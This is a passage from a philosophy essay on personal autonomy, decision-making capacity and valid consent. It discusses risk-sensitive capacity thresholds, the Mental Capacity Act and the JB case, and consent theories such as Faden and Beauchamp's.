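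Knutzen seems right about the child, because most of us would care more about her sensitivity to the reasons. The wife's case is harder. She can see that she will lose some friendships by moving to another city, and she thinks her husband's career matters more. Her critics and defenders disagree about whether she is blind to a value or has a different view of marriage.

Knutzen next compares ignorance of facts with ignorance of values. Someone who smokes without knowing the risks is less autonomous in smoking than someone who knows them. Another smoker might know the risk to her health but have no idea what is good for her or what reasons the risk gives her. Knutzen considers her just as blind as the smoker who doesn't know the risks, and he thinks a theorist who holds that ignorance of facts reduces autonomy has to explain why ignorance of values doesn't.

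A formal theorist does have an explanation, which one of Knutzen's own examples helps to supply. Tal tries to help a sick friend but poisons her because somebody has mislabelled the medicine. His ignorance makes him fail by his own standards, whereas the wife's alleged ignorance doesn't make her fail by hers, because she succeeds in living as she means to. Knutzen could reply that people want to live well, and not merely to live by their current idea of living well. That is probably true of most people, including the wife, but to show that her idea of living well is wrong, we would need a view of marriage that she rejects.

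His last argument, which matters most for the objective, concerns the reasons autonomy gives us. We usually think autonomy is worth promoting as well as respecting. Parents want their children to have valuable options and the ability to appreciate them, and it is easy to see why we should promote both. The reason to promote a person's reflective acceptance of her own desires is less clear, since making the wife even more wholehearted about deferring would hardly benefit her.

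But Knutzen also sees a difficulty for his own side, because the ability to respond to reasons is worth rather little if a person never uses it well. He is inclined to recognise two ideals: the capacity, which others must respect, and its successful exercise, which we have reason to promote. A helper who tried to maximise successful exercise would be maximising how well the person lives by the correct values, and the objective would lose most of its apparent neutrality.

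### Whether any account is neutral

Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that the usual contrast between "content-neutral" and "substantive" accounts is confused, because people use "content-neutral" in three ways. It can mean that an account excludes no decision in advance, that it also excludes no reason for a decision, or that it has no normative content at all, even in its list of competences.

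Freyenhagen seems right that no account could be neutral in this last sense. Dworkin's theory excludes manipulation, and we can't say what manipulation is in purely descriptive terms. An ability to reflect critically implies a standard for doing it properly. Even consistency is open to dispute. A man who really ought both to care for his ailing mother and to join the resistance isn't reasoning badly just because he can't reconcile the two.

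Freyenhagen then asks why anyone wanted neutrality. He is concerned with the threshold at which adults receive the full set of liberal rights, which liberals want to make compatible with *reasonable pluralism*, the fact that people who are open to argument still disagree about ethics after free and extended discussion. An account of autonomy could exclude some decisions and still be acceptable to all these people. Germany's Basic Law voids agreements that restrict the right to join a union, and British regulators have capped the interest on some loans. Freyenhagen reads such rules as limits on what an autonomous person can agree to. A purely procedural requirement might be more divisive, since some religious communities could reasonably object to a rule that people must examine their choices in a prescribed way.

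The legal examples are less persuasive than the argument about competence. A state may refuse to enforce a ruinous loan to protect people from exploitation, without denying that the borrower chose it autonomously. Freyenhagen admits that it is often unclear which justification a real law rests on. His test also gives little support to critics who say the devoted wife lacks autonomy, because many reasonable people would refuse to accept that claim. An account that excluded deference would therefore probably fail the test, though one that excluded slavery might pass.

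### Procedural replies

Some procedural theorists accept that any choice that passes their tests is autonomous. Christman grants that on his theory people could autonomously want subservient or even evil things, and he doesn't regard this as a defect.

Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, tries to address more of the critics' concerns without judging choices by their content. She keeps two procedural conditions, competence and Westlund's answerability, and applies them at many points in a person's past, present and future. Her example is a student who, at eighteen, weighs the alternatives sensibly, chooses nursing and seems autonomous. But earlier, everyone had applauded the student for helping a sick sibling, and her school's careers adviser had pointed her towards nursing. Walsh concludes that these pressures may have made the choice less autonomous, not that it wasn't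 autonomous.

The approach works well for the willing slave. A person may submit to somebody else, even for life, as long as she goes on being able to see that she could do otherwise. Walsh's nun keeps her vow of obedience on these terms. The slave does not, because he gives up his future ability to choose, as Mill pointed out. Walsh can say this without claiming that service is degrading. (Freyenhagen would still call Mill's ban on selling oneself a restriction on content, which supports his complaint about the labels.)

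It helps less with the wife's case. On Walsh's view, a choice that shows adequate present competence and reflection is autonomous, and its history affects only how autonomous it is. She also concedes that a person's assessment of her own past may itself be shaped by oppression, which was the critics' original objection. Her approach has the practical advantage of directing reformers to careers advice and unequal pay rather than to the woman's supposed defects.

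Procedural theorists also object that substantive tests permit too much interference. Serene Khader says these tests invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kinds of lives, and she quotes Oshana's admission that preserving autonomy sometimes requires "strong paternalistic intervention". Knutzen replies that everyone above a fairly low threshold of competence can have rights against interference, whether or not they choose well. He adds that what autonomy is and who may promote it are separate questions.

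This is a good defence of a theory of autonomy, because a philosopher can think the wife less than fully autonomous and still insist that everybody leave her alone. A helper who follows the objective cannot use this defence, because the sum to be maximised has no term for a right to be left alone. The charge is therefore a more serious problem for the objective than for any of the theories.

### The dilemma for the objective

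Suppose the helper scores the wife's self-direction procedurally, from 0 to 10, by how wholeheartedly she endorses her motives. If he leaves her alone, she scores 9 in each of the next three years, a total of 27. If he helps her find paid work and friends who disagree with her husband, she becomes torn about her marriage and scores 4, then 6, then 8, a total of 18. With these invented numbers and no discounting, he should leave her alone if he wants to maximise her total score.

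The result is worse if a wife resents her position. She would score low, and the helper could raise her score either by changing her position or by getting her used to it, which may well be easier. If he relied on years of gentle encouragement from her family, even a historical condition might let him count her adaptation as a success.

A substantive score avoids this result, but only because someone has already decided that a deferential life contains less self-direction than an independent one. That partly settles a question that Colburn's account leaves to each person. The proud wife would score low however carefully she had chosen, and the helper would have a reason to draw her out of the life she values.

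Garnett's account explains why both scores seem partly right. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. Someone who defers in this way is under another's rule, even if she is glad of it. He concludes that the wife may choose her marriage autonomously, even though the life she chooses is less autonomous. In *J*, the choice would count once and the years of deference many times, so the sum would nearly always go against her choice.

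Scoring answerability may be the best compromise. A helper could support it largely by talking with the wife and listening to her replies, without having to hope for any particular answer. This approach relies on far fewer contested values than Stoljar's or Oshana's conditions do, but it isn't neutral, because a community that prizes unquestioning obedience would object. It also won't satisfy critics who think the deference itself is the problem, since a wife who answers well may go on deferring exactly as before.

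Ruth's psychiatrist could use the same score. If Ruth's sister asks why she won't try the treatment, Ruth may have an answer of her own, or she may be unable to consider the question.

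## Can decision capacity be defined without valid consent?

If Ruth can't even consider her sister's question, that is a fact about her mind whether or not she agrees to the treatment. Her psychiatrist needs facts like this to judge her decision capacity, because neither her refusal nor the claim that her consent would be invalid can show that she lacks it.

### Capacity to do what?

Many accounts of capacity mention consent. Spike (2017), in *Informed Consent Is the Essence of Capacity Assessment*, calls informed consent the most important concept for understanding decision-making capacity and recommends the phrase "capacity to consent". He objects to clinicians' habit of treating capacity as a technical matter and calling in a psychiatrist to test it. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, treats capacity as having enough of the abilities needed for a task.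 He says that in most medical discussions the task is to give valid informed consent to treatment or to refuse it.

Neither account has to be circular, because we can say what a thing is for and then describe it separately. A locksmith can say that a key is for the shop door and then give its measurements. Similarly, "the ability to give valid consent" identifies the ability an assessor should look for. The definition becomes circular only if nobody can say more about that ability than that valid consent requires it. Spike is probably right about what the assessment is for, but a doctor assessing Ruth still has to know what to ask her.

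According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern idea of capacity arose with the doctrine of informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century. Once doctors began to let patients decide, they needed a fair way to tell who could. Goldberg, in *How Bioethics and Case Law Diverge in Assessments of Mental Capacity*, traces the usual criteria for capacity directly to court cases about informed consent and refusal. But although these criteria came out of disputes about consent, they don't mention it.

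### The four abilities

The list most clinicians use is the work of Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso. As Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, set it out, capacity for a decision consists of four abilities:

- *Understanding* the relevant information. Ruth seems to have this, since she accurately repeats what the psychiatrist told her.
- *Appreciation* of one's own condition and situation, which at a minimum means believing that the information applies to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an elderly woman who could state that her surgeons thought her gangrenous feet might kill her, but who went on talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.
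- *Reasoning* about the options, for example by weighing risks against benefits.
- *Communication* of a choice. Some stroke patients may have the other three abilities and no way to express a decision.

An assessor could test somebody choosing between two flats for all four abilities, so the list gives the psychiatrist what he was looking for. The MacCAT-T is an established instrument for measuring these abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that it measures them well.

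Some theorists want appreciation to also include a sense of what it would be like to live through the possible outcomes. The psychiatrist would be testing this if he asked whether Ruth can still imagine her life on the allotment. But he would need to compare her with other people, and psychologists have found that most of us are poor at predicting how we will feel. If he required a vivid and accurate picture of the future, he would have to find a large part of the population incapable.

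Pugh points out a smaller circle inside the list. Capacity includes the ability to understand the *material* information, roughly the information a doctor has to disclose. If information is material only when the particular patient can understand it, we can't determine what is material without knowing her capacity, and we can't assess her capacity without knowing what is material. Pugh avoids this circle by asking what most people can understand, weigh and use, a question we can answer before assessing her.

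The four abilities may not be enough. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, researchers interviewed ten young women with anorexia and tested them with the MacCAT-T. The women did about as well as healthy controls, although they told the interviewers that thinness mattered more to them than family, work or even life. Some critics conclude that the list omits something, perhaps values that don't come from a disorder. They may be right, though ten people are too few to settle it. But these critics start from the judgement that such patients should not be deciding, then look for a missing ability to explain it. An ability added for this reason depends on the judgement it is meant to support. One safeguard would be to define the ability so that a patient who *accepts* treatment could also be found to lack it.

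### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 supplies a legal test, which the judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) sets out in full. A person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the relevant time, his mind or brain is impaired or not working properly and he can't make the decision for himself as a result. He is unable to make a decision if he can't do one of the following:

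1. understand the information relevant to the decision,
2. retain it,
3. use or weigh it in making the decision, or
4. communicate the decision.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Everyone is presumed to have capacity. Anyone who claims that a person lacks it must prove this on the balance of probabilities, and must first have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

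Pugh notes that the Act differs from Appelbaum and Grisso's account in three ways. It has no separate requirement of appreciation, it does not require the person to weigh information *rationally*, and it adds the requirement that the inability result from an impairment of the mind or brain. Ruth's psychiatrist would therefore have to show both that she can't use or weigh what he has told her and that her depression is the reason. None of this depends on the idea of consent, and the same test covers decisions of every kind, including many that are not decisions to consent.

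The judgment contrasts this "function" approach with two others that the Law Commission considered before the Act. On an "outcome" approach, an assessor judges capacity by what the person decides, so he can call a refusal incompetent because he thinks it foolish and then overrule it because it is incompetent. That is the psychiatrist's circle in its crudest form. On a "status" approach, the assessor goes by age or diagnosis. This is not circular, but it is wrong about a great many people, as a meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite makes clear. For *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (2011), Sessums and colleagues collected English-language studies of instruments for assessing capacity to make treatment decisions, limiting themselves to instruments that a doctor could use in the office or at the bedside. They found these rates of incapacity:

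| Group | Lacking capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Healthy elderly adults | 2.8% |
| Patients with mild cognitive impairment | 20% |
| Medical inpatients | 26% |
| Nursing home residents | 44% |
| Patients with learning disabilities | 68% |

Even in the last group, about a third had capacity, and an assessor who went by diagnosis would have overruled all of them. But we can't use these figures to decide how much ability a person ought to need, because each study had to set that threshold before it could count anyone.

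The outcome can still affect an assessment under the Act, through the words "use or weigh". Pugh cites a judge who found that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity because her obsessive fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. To an observer, being unable to weigh a consideration looks much like giving it very little weight. The judge may well have been right, but the evidence of incapacity has to be something other than the refusal to eat. Ruth's psychiatrist could ask her what would make the treatment worth trying for somebody else with her illness, and then see whether she can apply her answer to herself.

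### When a definition mentions consent harmlessly

JB, a 38-year-old man with autism and probable brain damage from epilepsy, badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and his own right to say no. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind halfway through. His local authority went to court over whether he had capacity to decide about sexual relations. If he lacked capacity, he could have no sexual relations at all, because under the Act nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf.

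The first judge asked whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations, and decided that he could, because the other person's consent was not relevant to that question. The Court of Appeal asked instead whether he could decide to *engage in* them. Someone who means to start a sexual encounter needs to know that the other person's consent is required. The Supreme Court upheld this approach. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary, the information relevant to JB's decision includes that the other person must be able to consent, and must in fact consent before and throughout the sexual activity.

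JB's capacity therefore depends partly on his understanding of consent, but the definition is not circular, because the consent in question is the other person's and is one of the facts JB has to understand. Similarly, the capacity to buy a house requires understanding that the owner must agree to sell, and this does not make its definition circular.

The definition isn't circular even when each partner's capacity depends on understanding that the other needs capacity. JB must understand that his partner has to be *able* to consent, which means that she needs capacity too. If she also had a disability and wanted to initiate sex, her capacity would in turn depend on understanding that he needs it. But each of them only has to understand a general rule, and we can find out whether JB understands it without first finding out whether any particular woman has capacity. Somebody would have to explain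 to him what being able to consent involves, and they could do this by describing the four abilities without referring to consent.

Ruth's case has the same harmless feature. To decide about her treatment, she ought to know that doctors normally need her agreement.

### How much ability is enough

We can define the abilities that make up decision capacity without mentioning consent, but we still have to say how much of them a person needs. Ruth may understand her treatment better than her sister does and less well than a nurse, but we can't tell from the description of understanding which of them understands it well enough. Most theorists agree that ordinary adults must count as capable most of the time, but that rules out only very high thresholds. A low threshold counts some people as capable who can't really decide for themselves, while a high one excludes some who can.

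One common answer is that the threshold should rise with the risk. In an English case that Pugh quotes, the Court of Appeal held: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Suppose an assessor gives a patient's abilities a score *a* between 0 and 1. Let *H* be the expected harm of doing as she decides, and let *w* be the importance of letting a fully able person decide for herself. A simple threshold that rises with risk is then

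$$\theta=\frac{H}{w}$$

and the patient has capacity if *a* is at least θ. Take *w* = 10, and suppose that another invented patient, Ivy, scores 0.6. She turns down a stronger painkiller, with an expected harm of 3. The threshold is 0.3, so she has capacity. A week later she turns down an operation that she would probably die without, and the expected harm is 8. The threshold is now 0.8, and she lacks capacity. If the two choices are equally complicated and her mind is as clear as it was, the only thing that has changed is how badly her decision could turn out.

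Many clinicians seem to proceed this way. Fogal and Schwan point to guidance from the American Bar Association, the American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association, and to an experimental video survey by Kim and colleagues (2006). In the survey, the risks and benefits of the patient's situation clearly influenced clinicians experienced in assessing capacity. This evidence about practice fits more than one explanation. The clinicians may have had good reason to demand more ability when more was at stake, or they may just have been reluctant to let patients choose badly.

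Theorists have not settled whether the threshold for decision-making capacity should depend on risk. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) systematically reviewed the arguments on both sides. Fogal and Schwan take the review to show that most theorists favour thresholds that depend on risk. They add that the review may make the idea look more controversial than it is, because it omits writers who accept the idea without arguing for it.

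English law now seems to accept only a weaker version of the view that riskier decisions require more capacity. The Mental Capacity Act's Code of Practice says that when a decision could have grave consequences, it is even more important that the person understands the relevant information. Pugh reports that the courts have demanded more ability for risky decisions only when these also involve more complicated information. That is easier to defend, since a more complicated choice takes more understanding. But a dangerous choice can be simple. It is easy to understand why refusing a blood transfusion while bleeding heavily is dangerous, and much harder to follow some harmless board games.

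### Hansel and Gretel

Fogal and Schwan argue that a threshold like Ivy's makes the idea of capacity useless for justifying anything. In their example, two forty-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, have a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each has had sepsis from an infected big toe, and the doctors want to amputate the toe. Both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors and partly because they don't like the idea of losing a toe. Another bout of sepsis would be treatable in Gretel but would almost certainly kill Hansel, who also has diabetes and a respiratory disease. Fogal and Schwan stipulate that the choices are equally complex and that the patients have exactly the same abilities, but they think the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal.

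A threshold that rises with risk gives exactly this result, since Hansel falls below his and Gretel is above hers. The trouble comes when the doctors explain themselves. The usual justification runs:

1. If a patient has capacity, respecting her autonomy means doing as she decides.
2. We ought to respect her autonomy, even at some cost to her welfare.
3. So if she has capacity, we ought to do as she decides.

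On the same view, we have no such reason to defer to a patient without capacity, and her doctors may decide by what is good for her. But Hansel's refusal is as autonomous as Gretel's. It comes from the same kind of mind in the same way, and the greater danger doesn't make it less his own. (High stakes can reduce autonomy indirectly, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is large, but nothing like that is happening to Hansel.) A doctor who says that Hansel "lacks capacity" is therefore overruling a fairly autonomous choice for Hansel's own good, while describing the case as if autonomy were not at issue. Fogal and Schwan think such paternalism is sometimes right, but they object to concealing it.

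They go on to argue that a finding of capacity restates the conclusion it should support. Ivy's threshold shows why. She has capacity when *a* ≥ *H*/*w*. Multiplying both sides by *w* gives

$$w\,a\ \ge\ H$$

In words, the importance of letting someone with Ivy's abilities decide is at least as great as the expected harm of letting her. But that is the judgement that she should have decisional authority. A doctor who says "Ivy should decide because she has capacity" is saying that she should decide because, on balance, she should decide. Fogal and Schwan credit earlier versions of this objection to Mark Wicclair and Carl Elliott.

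This is the circle in justification, and it remains even though we can describe *a*, *H* and *w* without using the word "consent".

The obvious remedy, a threshold that ignores risk, would give Hansel and Gretel the same verdict because they have the same abilities. A low threshold lets Hansel refuse, and he will probably die. A high one allows the doctors to cut off Gretel's toe against her will for a modest benefit. Fogal and Schwan find both results unacceptable. A strict opponent of paternalism could consistently accept the first, but would then have to honour a fatal refusal from anyone who passes a test easy enough for Gretel to pass.

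### Defending the threshold

Dan Brock, who worked on the question with Allen Buchanan, is among the best-known defenders of thresholds that rise with risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the defence is that we assess capacity because we care about both freedom and welfare. If we cared only about freedom, we would honour any choice a patient could express. Every threshold is therefore a balance between the two, and we strike that balance more carefully when we let the threshold rise with risk.

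This reply accepts Fogal and Schwan's description but denies that it is a fault. Whether it succeeds depends largely on when the weighing happens. Licensing authorities set higher medical standards for lorry drivers than for car drivers because lorries can do more damage. These standards balance freedom against safety, but a lorry licence is still a good reason to let someone drive a lorry, since nobody designed the standard around her. A hospital could likewise decide in advance how much ability each class of decision requires. Its findings of capacity could then justify how it treats a patient's choice, because they would apply a rule. A doctor who sets the level at the bedside, after hearing what the patient wants, has no such rule to apply. Fogal and Schwan's objection therefore seems right about bedside judgements but probably too strong about thresholds fixed beforehand. Even with a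 fixed rule, the hospital should admit that it sometimes overrules people like Hansel for their own good.

Another defence appeals to uncertainty. Suppose capacity itself doesn't vary with risk, but assessors often can't be sure who has it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has it, *F* the cost of wrongly honouring her choice, and *N* the cost of wrongly overruling it. Honouring her choice is then the better policy when

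$$p\ \ge\ \frac{F}{F+N}$$

If *F* and *N* are both 4, a probability of one half is enough. If the choice is more dangerous and *F* rises to 16, the doctor needs to be 80 per cent sure. The danger changes only how much proof the doctor needs, so capacity stays separate from welfare. But Pugh points out that *N* may rise as well, because people often care more about making their own serious decisions than their own trivial ones. If *N* also rises to 16, the required probability falls back to one half. He thinks the defence might still work if it took account of how much the decision matters to the particular patient. Even then, it couldn't distinguish Hansel from Gretel, because we know that their abilities are the same. An English court couldn't adopt it either, because the Act fixes the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities for every decision.

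Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that if the threshold depends on risk, a patient can have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although she has to understand and weigh the same information either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the analogy of a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is equally skilful whether a failure would lose her a place at chef school or only spoil her breakfast. Defenders of a risk-based threshold can agree and reply that it is fair to demand more skill when more depends on it, but then they are protecting the patient rather than measuring her abilities. For Ruth, the asymmetry could mean that she has capacity as long as she agrees with her psychiatrist.

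Pugh reads Culver and Gert as keeping capacity separate from whether a decision is rational, while allowing doctors to overrule some irrational decisions by patients who have capacity. (The Stanford Encyclopedia instead describes them as willing to call such patients incompetent.) On Pugh's reading, they can give Hansel and Gretel the same verdict on capacity and still treat them differently, because capacity no longer determines who decides. That avoids the circle, but doctors then need a separate justification for overruling a capable patient and must say openly that they are doing so.

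Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, are more worried about patients who lose their authority too easily. They call the usual kind of capacity "comparative", because it requires the patient to compare her options, and add "burdens-based" and "goals-based" capacity. A patient who can't compare all her options may still have the capacity to refuse because of a burden she won't accept, or because treatment would defeat a goal she cares about most. Ruth might qualify, since she says the treatment frightens her. Fogal and Schwan sympathise, but reply that their own objection applies to all three kinds, because each is still a yes-or-no verdict that depends on risk and settles who decides.

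### A scale instead of a verdict

Fogal and Schwan would stop using findings of capacity in ethical reasoning, although they leave the legal question aside. They want a graded measure of how autonomous a patient's decision is, validated by psychologists and kept separate from welfare. The doctor would then weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare, her values, any harm the treatment would impose, and fairness. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* (2021) had already questioned the usual gatekeeping role of capacity, in which concern for autonomy applies if and only if the patient has capacity.

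In Ivy's case the numbers would stay the same. Her refusal of the painkiller would stand because its weight of 6 exceeds the expected harm of 3, but her refusal of the operation, also with a weight of 6, would not stand against an expected harm of 8. Only the doctor's explanation would change. Instead of "Ivy lacks capacity", he would write that her refusal is fairly autonomous, but not autonomous enough to outweigh the likelihood of her death. Ivy or her family could then argue with him about the weights. That is an improvement, although Fogal and Schwan have so far described what the measure should be like without building one.

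Their proposal may still contain a threshold. They allow for a level of autonomy, within reach of most adults, above which a refusal is decisive for practical purposes. Someone has to set that level, presumably by weighing freedom against welfare. So the proposal does not entirely remove the circle, but the weighing would happen once, for everybody, as it does with the lorry licence.

For patients below that level, the scale suits the autonomy objective rather well. Ruth's refusal would at least have some weight of its own, unlike in *J*. But if her psychiatrist may also count the self-direction she would regain, a large enough expected gain could outweigh her refusal, just as the risk of death outweighs Ivy's. So it matters a great deal whether Ruth is above the level, and her psychiatrist can't fairly decide that using a level he chose after she refused.

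## Can valid consent be defined without decision capacity?

The circle would also break if Ruth's psychiatrist could define valid consent without mentioning capacity. Suppose Ruth changes her mind and agrees to the treatment. The psychiatrist then needs to know what her agreement changes, and what must be true of her for it to change anything.

### A power to change what others may do

Until Ruth agrees to treatment, she has a claim against the psychiatrist that he not treat her, and he has a matching duty. As Pugh explains, many such claims come with a second-order power to waive them. If Ruth agrees to an injection, she waives her claim against it, and the psychiatrist no longer wrongs her by giving it. Philosophers call this a *normative power*, a power to change people's rights and duties by expressing one's will. According to *Consent and Normativity*, almost everyone accepts that valid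 consent has this effect.

The effect is limited. Pugh points out that consent doesn't oblige a doctor to provide the treatment, and that other objections may remain, such as somebody else's better claim to a scarce drug. Consent is also no defence to some serious harms in criminal law.

Refusing doesn't use the power to waive a claim, so the claim stays in place. Even if Ruth's refusal were invalid, the psychiatrist would still not have permission, because nobody would have waived her claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, authority would then pass to an advance directive or a proxy. The psychiatrist would need permission from someone else who holds the power, or a reason strong enough to override Ruth's claim.

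Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, separates what a person has to do to give consent from how informed, free and competent she must be for that consent to create a permission. Philosophers disagree about whether the act of consent is a state of mind or outward behaviour. *Permissive consent* defends the behavioural view, arguing that nobody can complete an act of consent in the mind alone. Joseph Raz's definition, which appears in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, combines the two. He defines consent as behaviour that a person undertakes in the belief that it will change somebody else's normative situation, and that it will do so partly because she has that belief. She needn't want the change. For example, someone who walks into a park after reading that visitors must obey the rules may only want to enjoy the park.

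This act takes some understanding, but much less than decision capacity does. A six-year-old can tell a nurse that she may take his blood, knowing that this is meant to give her permission. A woman with severe delusions can sign a consent form with the same understanding.

Some philosophers would not call these acts consent. John Kleinig, whom Pugh quotes, says that invalid consent "no more counts as consent than an invalid vote counts as a vote". Pugh agrees about coerced consent, but thinks agreement from a patient without capacity still matters morally. Treating such a patient is easier to justify if she agrees than if she objects, partly because she will probably be less distressed and partly because she gets some say in what happens to her.

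"Able to consent" can therefore mean able to perform the act of consenting, or having the power to waive a claim by doing so. Anybody can say "I sentence you to three years", but only a judge can sentence someone by saying it, because the rules give her that power regardless of her skill with words. Similarly, Ruth may be able to perform the act of consenting without having the power to waive her claim. We can define valid consent as a successful use of that power, without mentioning mental abilities.

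But the psychiatrist can't tell from it whether Ruth holds the power. The usual answer depends on capacity again. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry applies its consent requirement to a "sufficiently capacitated adult". *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires a person to understand only three things (that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to), but it still requires her to be capable of autonomous decision-making. A theorist who wants to do without capacity needs another way to specify whose consent counts.

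### Starting from the decision itself

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is *autonomous authorisation*, which a patient gives if she

1. substantially understands what she is agreeing to,
2. is substantially free from control by others,
3. acts intentionally, and
4. authorises the professional to go ahead.

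The last condition excludes mere submission. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't authorised it. Someone who authorises a treatment takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person the authority to carry it out.

Faden and Beauchamp deliberately left competence off the list. They think that if a patient's consent is autonomous enough, it doesn't matter whether she counts as competent under some legal or psychiatric standard. They treat disclosure the same way, since a doctor who needs an operation may already know everything her surgeon could tell her.

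The first condition might still presuppose capacity. Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, considers the suggestion that understanding presupposes capacity, because a person with the capacity can fail to understand, but no one can understand without it. This is true, but we can still say what understanding is without defining capacity. Similarly, anyone who has swum a length was able to do so, but we can describe what she did without defining the ability. Pugh makes the point more generally by separating the conditions of consent from the abilities needed to meet them. We can say what an autonomous decision is and then define capacity as whatever abilities make one possible. Jansen adds that capacity may also involve appreciation. If so, a theorist can add appreciation to the conditions of consent, as another thing the patient has to do.

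Pugh himself adds a condition of rationality. Besides understanding the treatment, the patient must endorse her desire for it, on the basis of what she believes she has reason to do. He gives the example of Joe, who must choose pain relief for surgery to remove a tumour from his diaphragm. Without good pain relief, his lung will probably collapse and he may get a fatal pneumonia. An epidural would work best, but it carries a very small risk of damage to his spinal cord. If Joe is a professional athlete who thinks life would not be worth living if he were paralysed, he may rationally choose a weaker drug. Pugh's condition is harder to satisfy than Faden and Beauchamp's, but it doesn't refer to capacity either.

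The two accounts may disagree about Ruth. Faden and Beauchamp describe an informed refusal as an act that meets the first three conditions and withholds authorisation. Ruth understands the treatment, nobody is controlling her, and she means what she says, so she seems to meet all three. The result of a parallel test built on Pugh's condition would depend on whether her fear gives her what she takes to be a reason, or only stops her from considering her reasons.

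The fourth condition causes more difficulty than the first. Faden and Beauchamp write that a person who authorises something uses "whatever right, power, or control he or she possesses". If authorising means *succeeding* in giving permission, then Ruth must already hold the power to give it, but we wanted the account to explain who holds that power. If authorising only means acting with the intention of giving permission, the account is not circular, but we need a further principle to get from the intention to the permission. Faden and Beauchamp's principle is that autonomous persons are rightfully the ones who decide. They describe an autonomous person by her cognitive skills and character traits, so the principle doesn't rely on a prior idea of valid consent. But it is a moral claim, which no definition of consent could establish.

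### Starting from a rule

Faden and Beauchamp's other sense of consent is *effective consent*, which is consent that satisfies the institution's rules, whatever those are. They imagine nineteen-year-old twins, Carol and Martie. Martie was born with one kidney and needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has expected this for years, talks it over with the surgeons and her friends, and agrees to donate. Her parents, who were abroad at the time, sue the hospital because people in that state can't consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. Carol has given an autonomous authorisation but not an effective consent. Consent can also be effective without being an autonomous authorisation. Under a 1975 North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't.

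A definition of valid consent based on the rule "Anyone aged twenty-one or over may consent" would not be circular, because the rule mentions age and not capacity. But avoiding circularity is a very low standard. Faden and Beauchamp mention societies in which people think only the village chief is competent to consent, and a rule that only the chief may consent would not be circular either.

We need a reason to prefer the age rule, and the usual one is that age is a rough marker of maturity, experience and judgement. This reintroduces mental abilities, but as part of the justification for the rule rather than its content. A surgeon can also apply the rule by checking a driving licence, without examining anyone's mind. However, the rule misclassifies people like Carol, and Faden and Beauchamp note a trend towards assessing minors individually for some kinds of treatment.

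An age rule on its own would also let a forty-year-old with severe delusions consent to anything. Most legal systems therefore also require competence. Faden and Beauchamp call competence a gatekeeper, since it separates people whose consent doctors must seek from people for whom someone else decides. They say that using it this way involves three choices: which abilities matter, how much of each is enough, and which test to use. All three depend on values as well as facts.

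*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* denies that the two senses are as separate as this suggests. It interprets critics who call informed consent a legal fiction as meaning that the law treats anyone who has given legally valid consent as having been autonomous in that task, whether or not they were. Faden and Beauchamp drew their distinction partly to avoid that embarrassing conclusion. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation, which we can still explain without mentioning effective consent.

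### Fair terms between two parties

Both of Faden and Beauchamp's senses treat consent mainly as something the patient does. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, treat it as a transaction that must be fair to both sides. Writing mostly about medical research, they reject the view that consent is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation. They argue that this view keeps people who lack substantial understanding from joining a study, even when joining would fit their preferences and probably benefit them, or at least not harm them. They also argue that it leaves investigators unsure when they may rely on someone's consent, and gives them more responsibility for other people's understanding than is reasonable.

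Jansen discusses a patient, Ellen, who has had a fair opportunity to learn about a routine procedure but doesn't want to. Jansen suggests that Ellen's consent, though uninformed, may make the procedure permissible. Many people agree to a filling or a blood test in much the same way, and it would be strange to say that their clinicians wrong them.

Research is a harder case for the fair transaction model. Jansen imagines someone like Ellen who agrees to join a trial, and a researcher who knows that she has learned nothing about it. If the researcher shouldn't enrol her, the model has trouble explaining why, because she had the opportunity to learn about it.

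The word "fair" tacitly assumes capacity. A leaflet doesn't give a fair opportunity to somebody who can't read, and a conversation wouldn't give one to Ruth if her illness stopped her from thinking about what the psychiatrist said. As PRIM&R's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance* notes, the model doesn't require comprehension for valid consent. But a person must still be able to understand, or the opportunity is of no use to her. So Miller and Wertheimer probably can't explain valid consent without appealing to capacity at all, but they can explain capacity as the ability to use a fair opportunity, without relying on valid consent.

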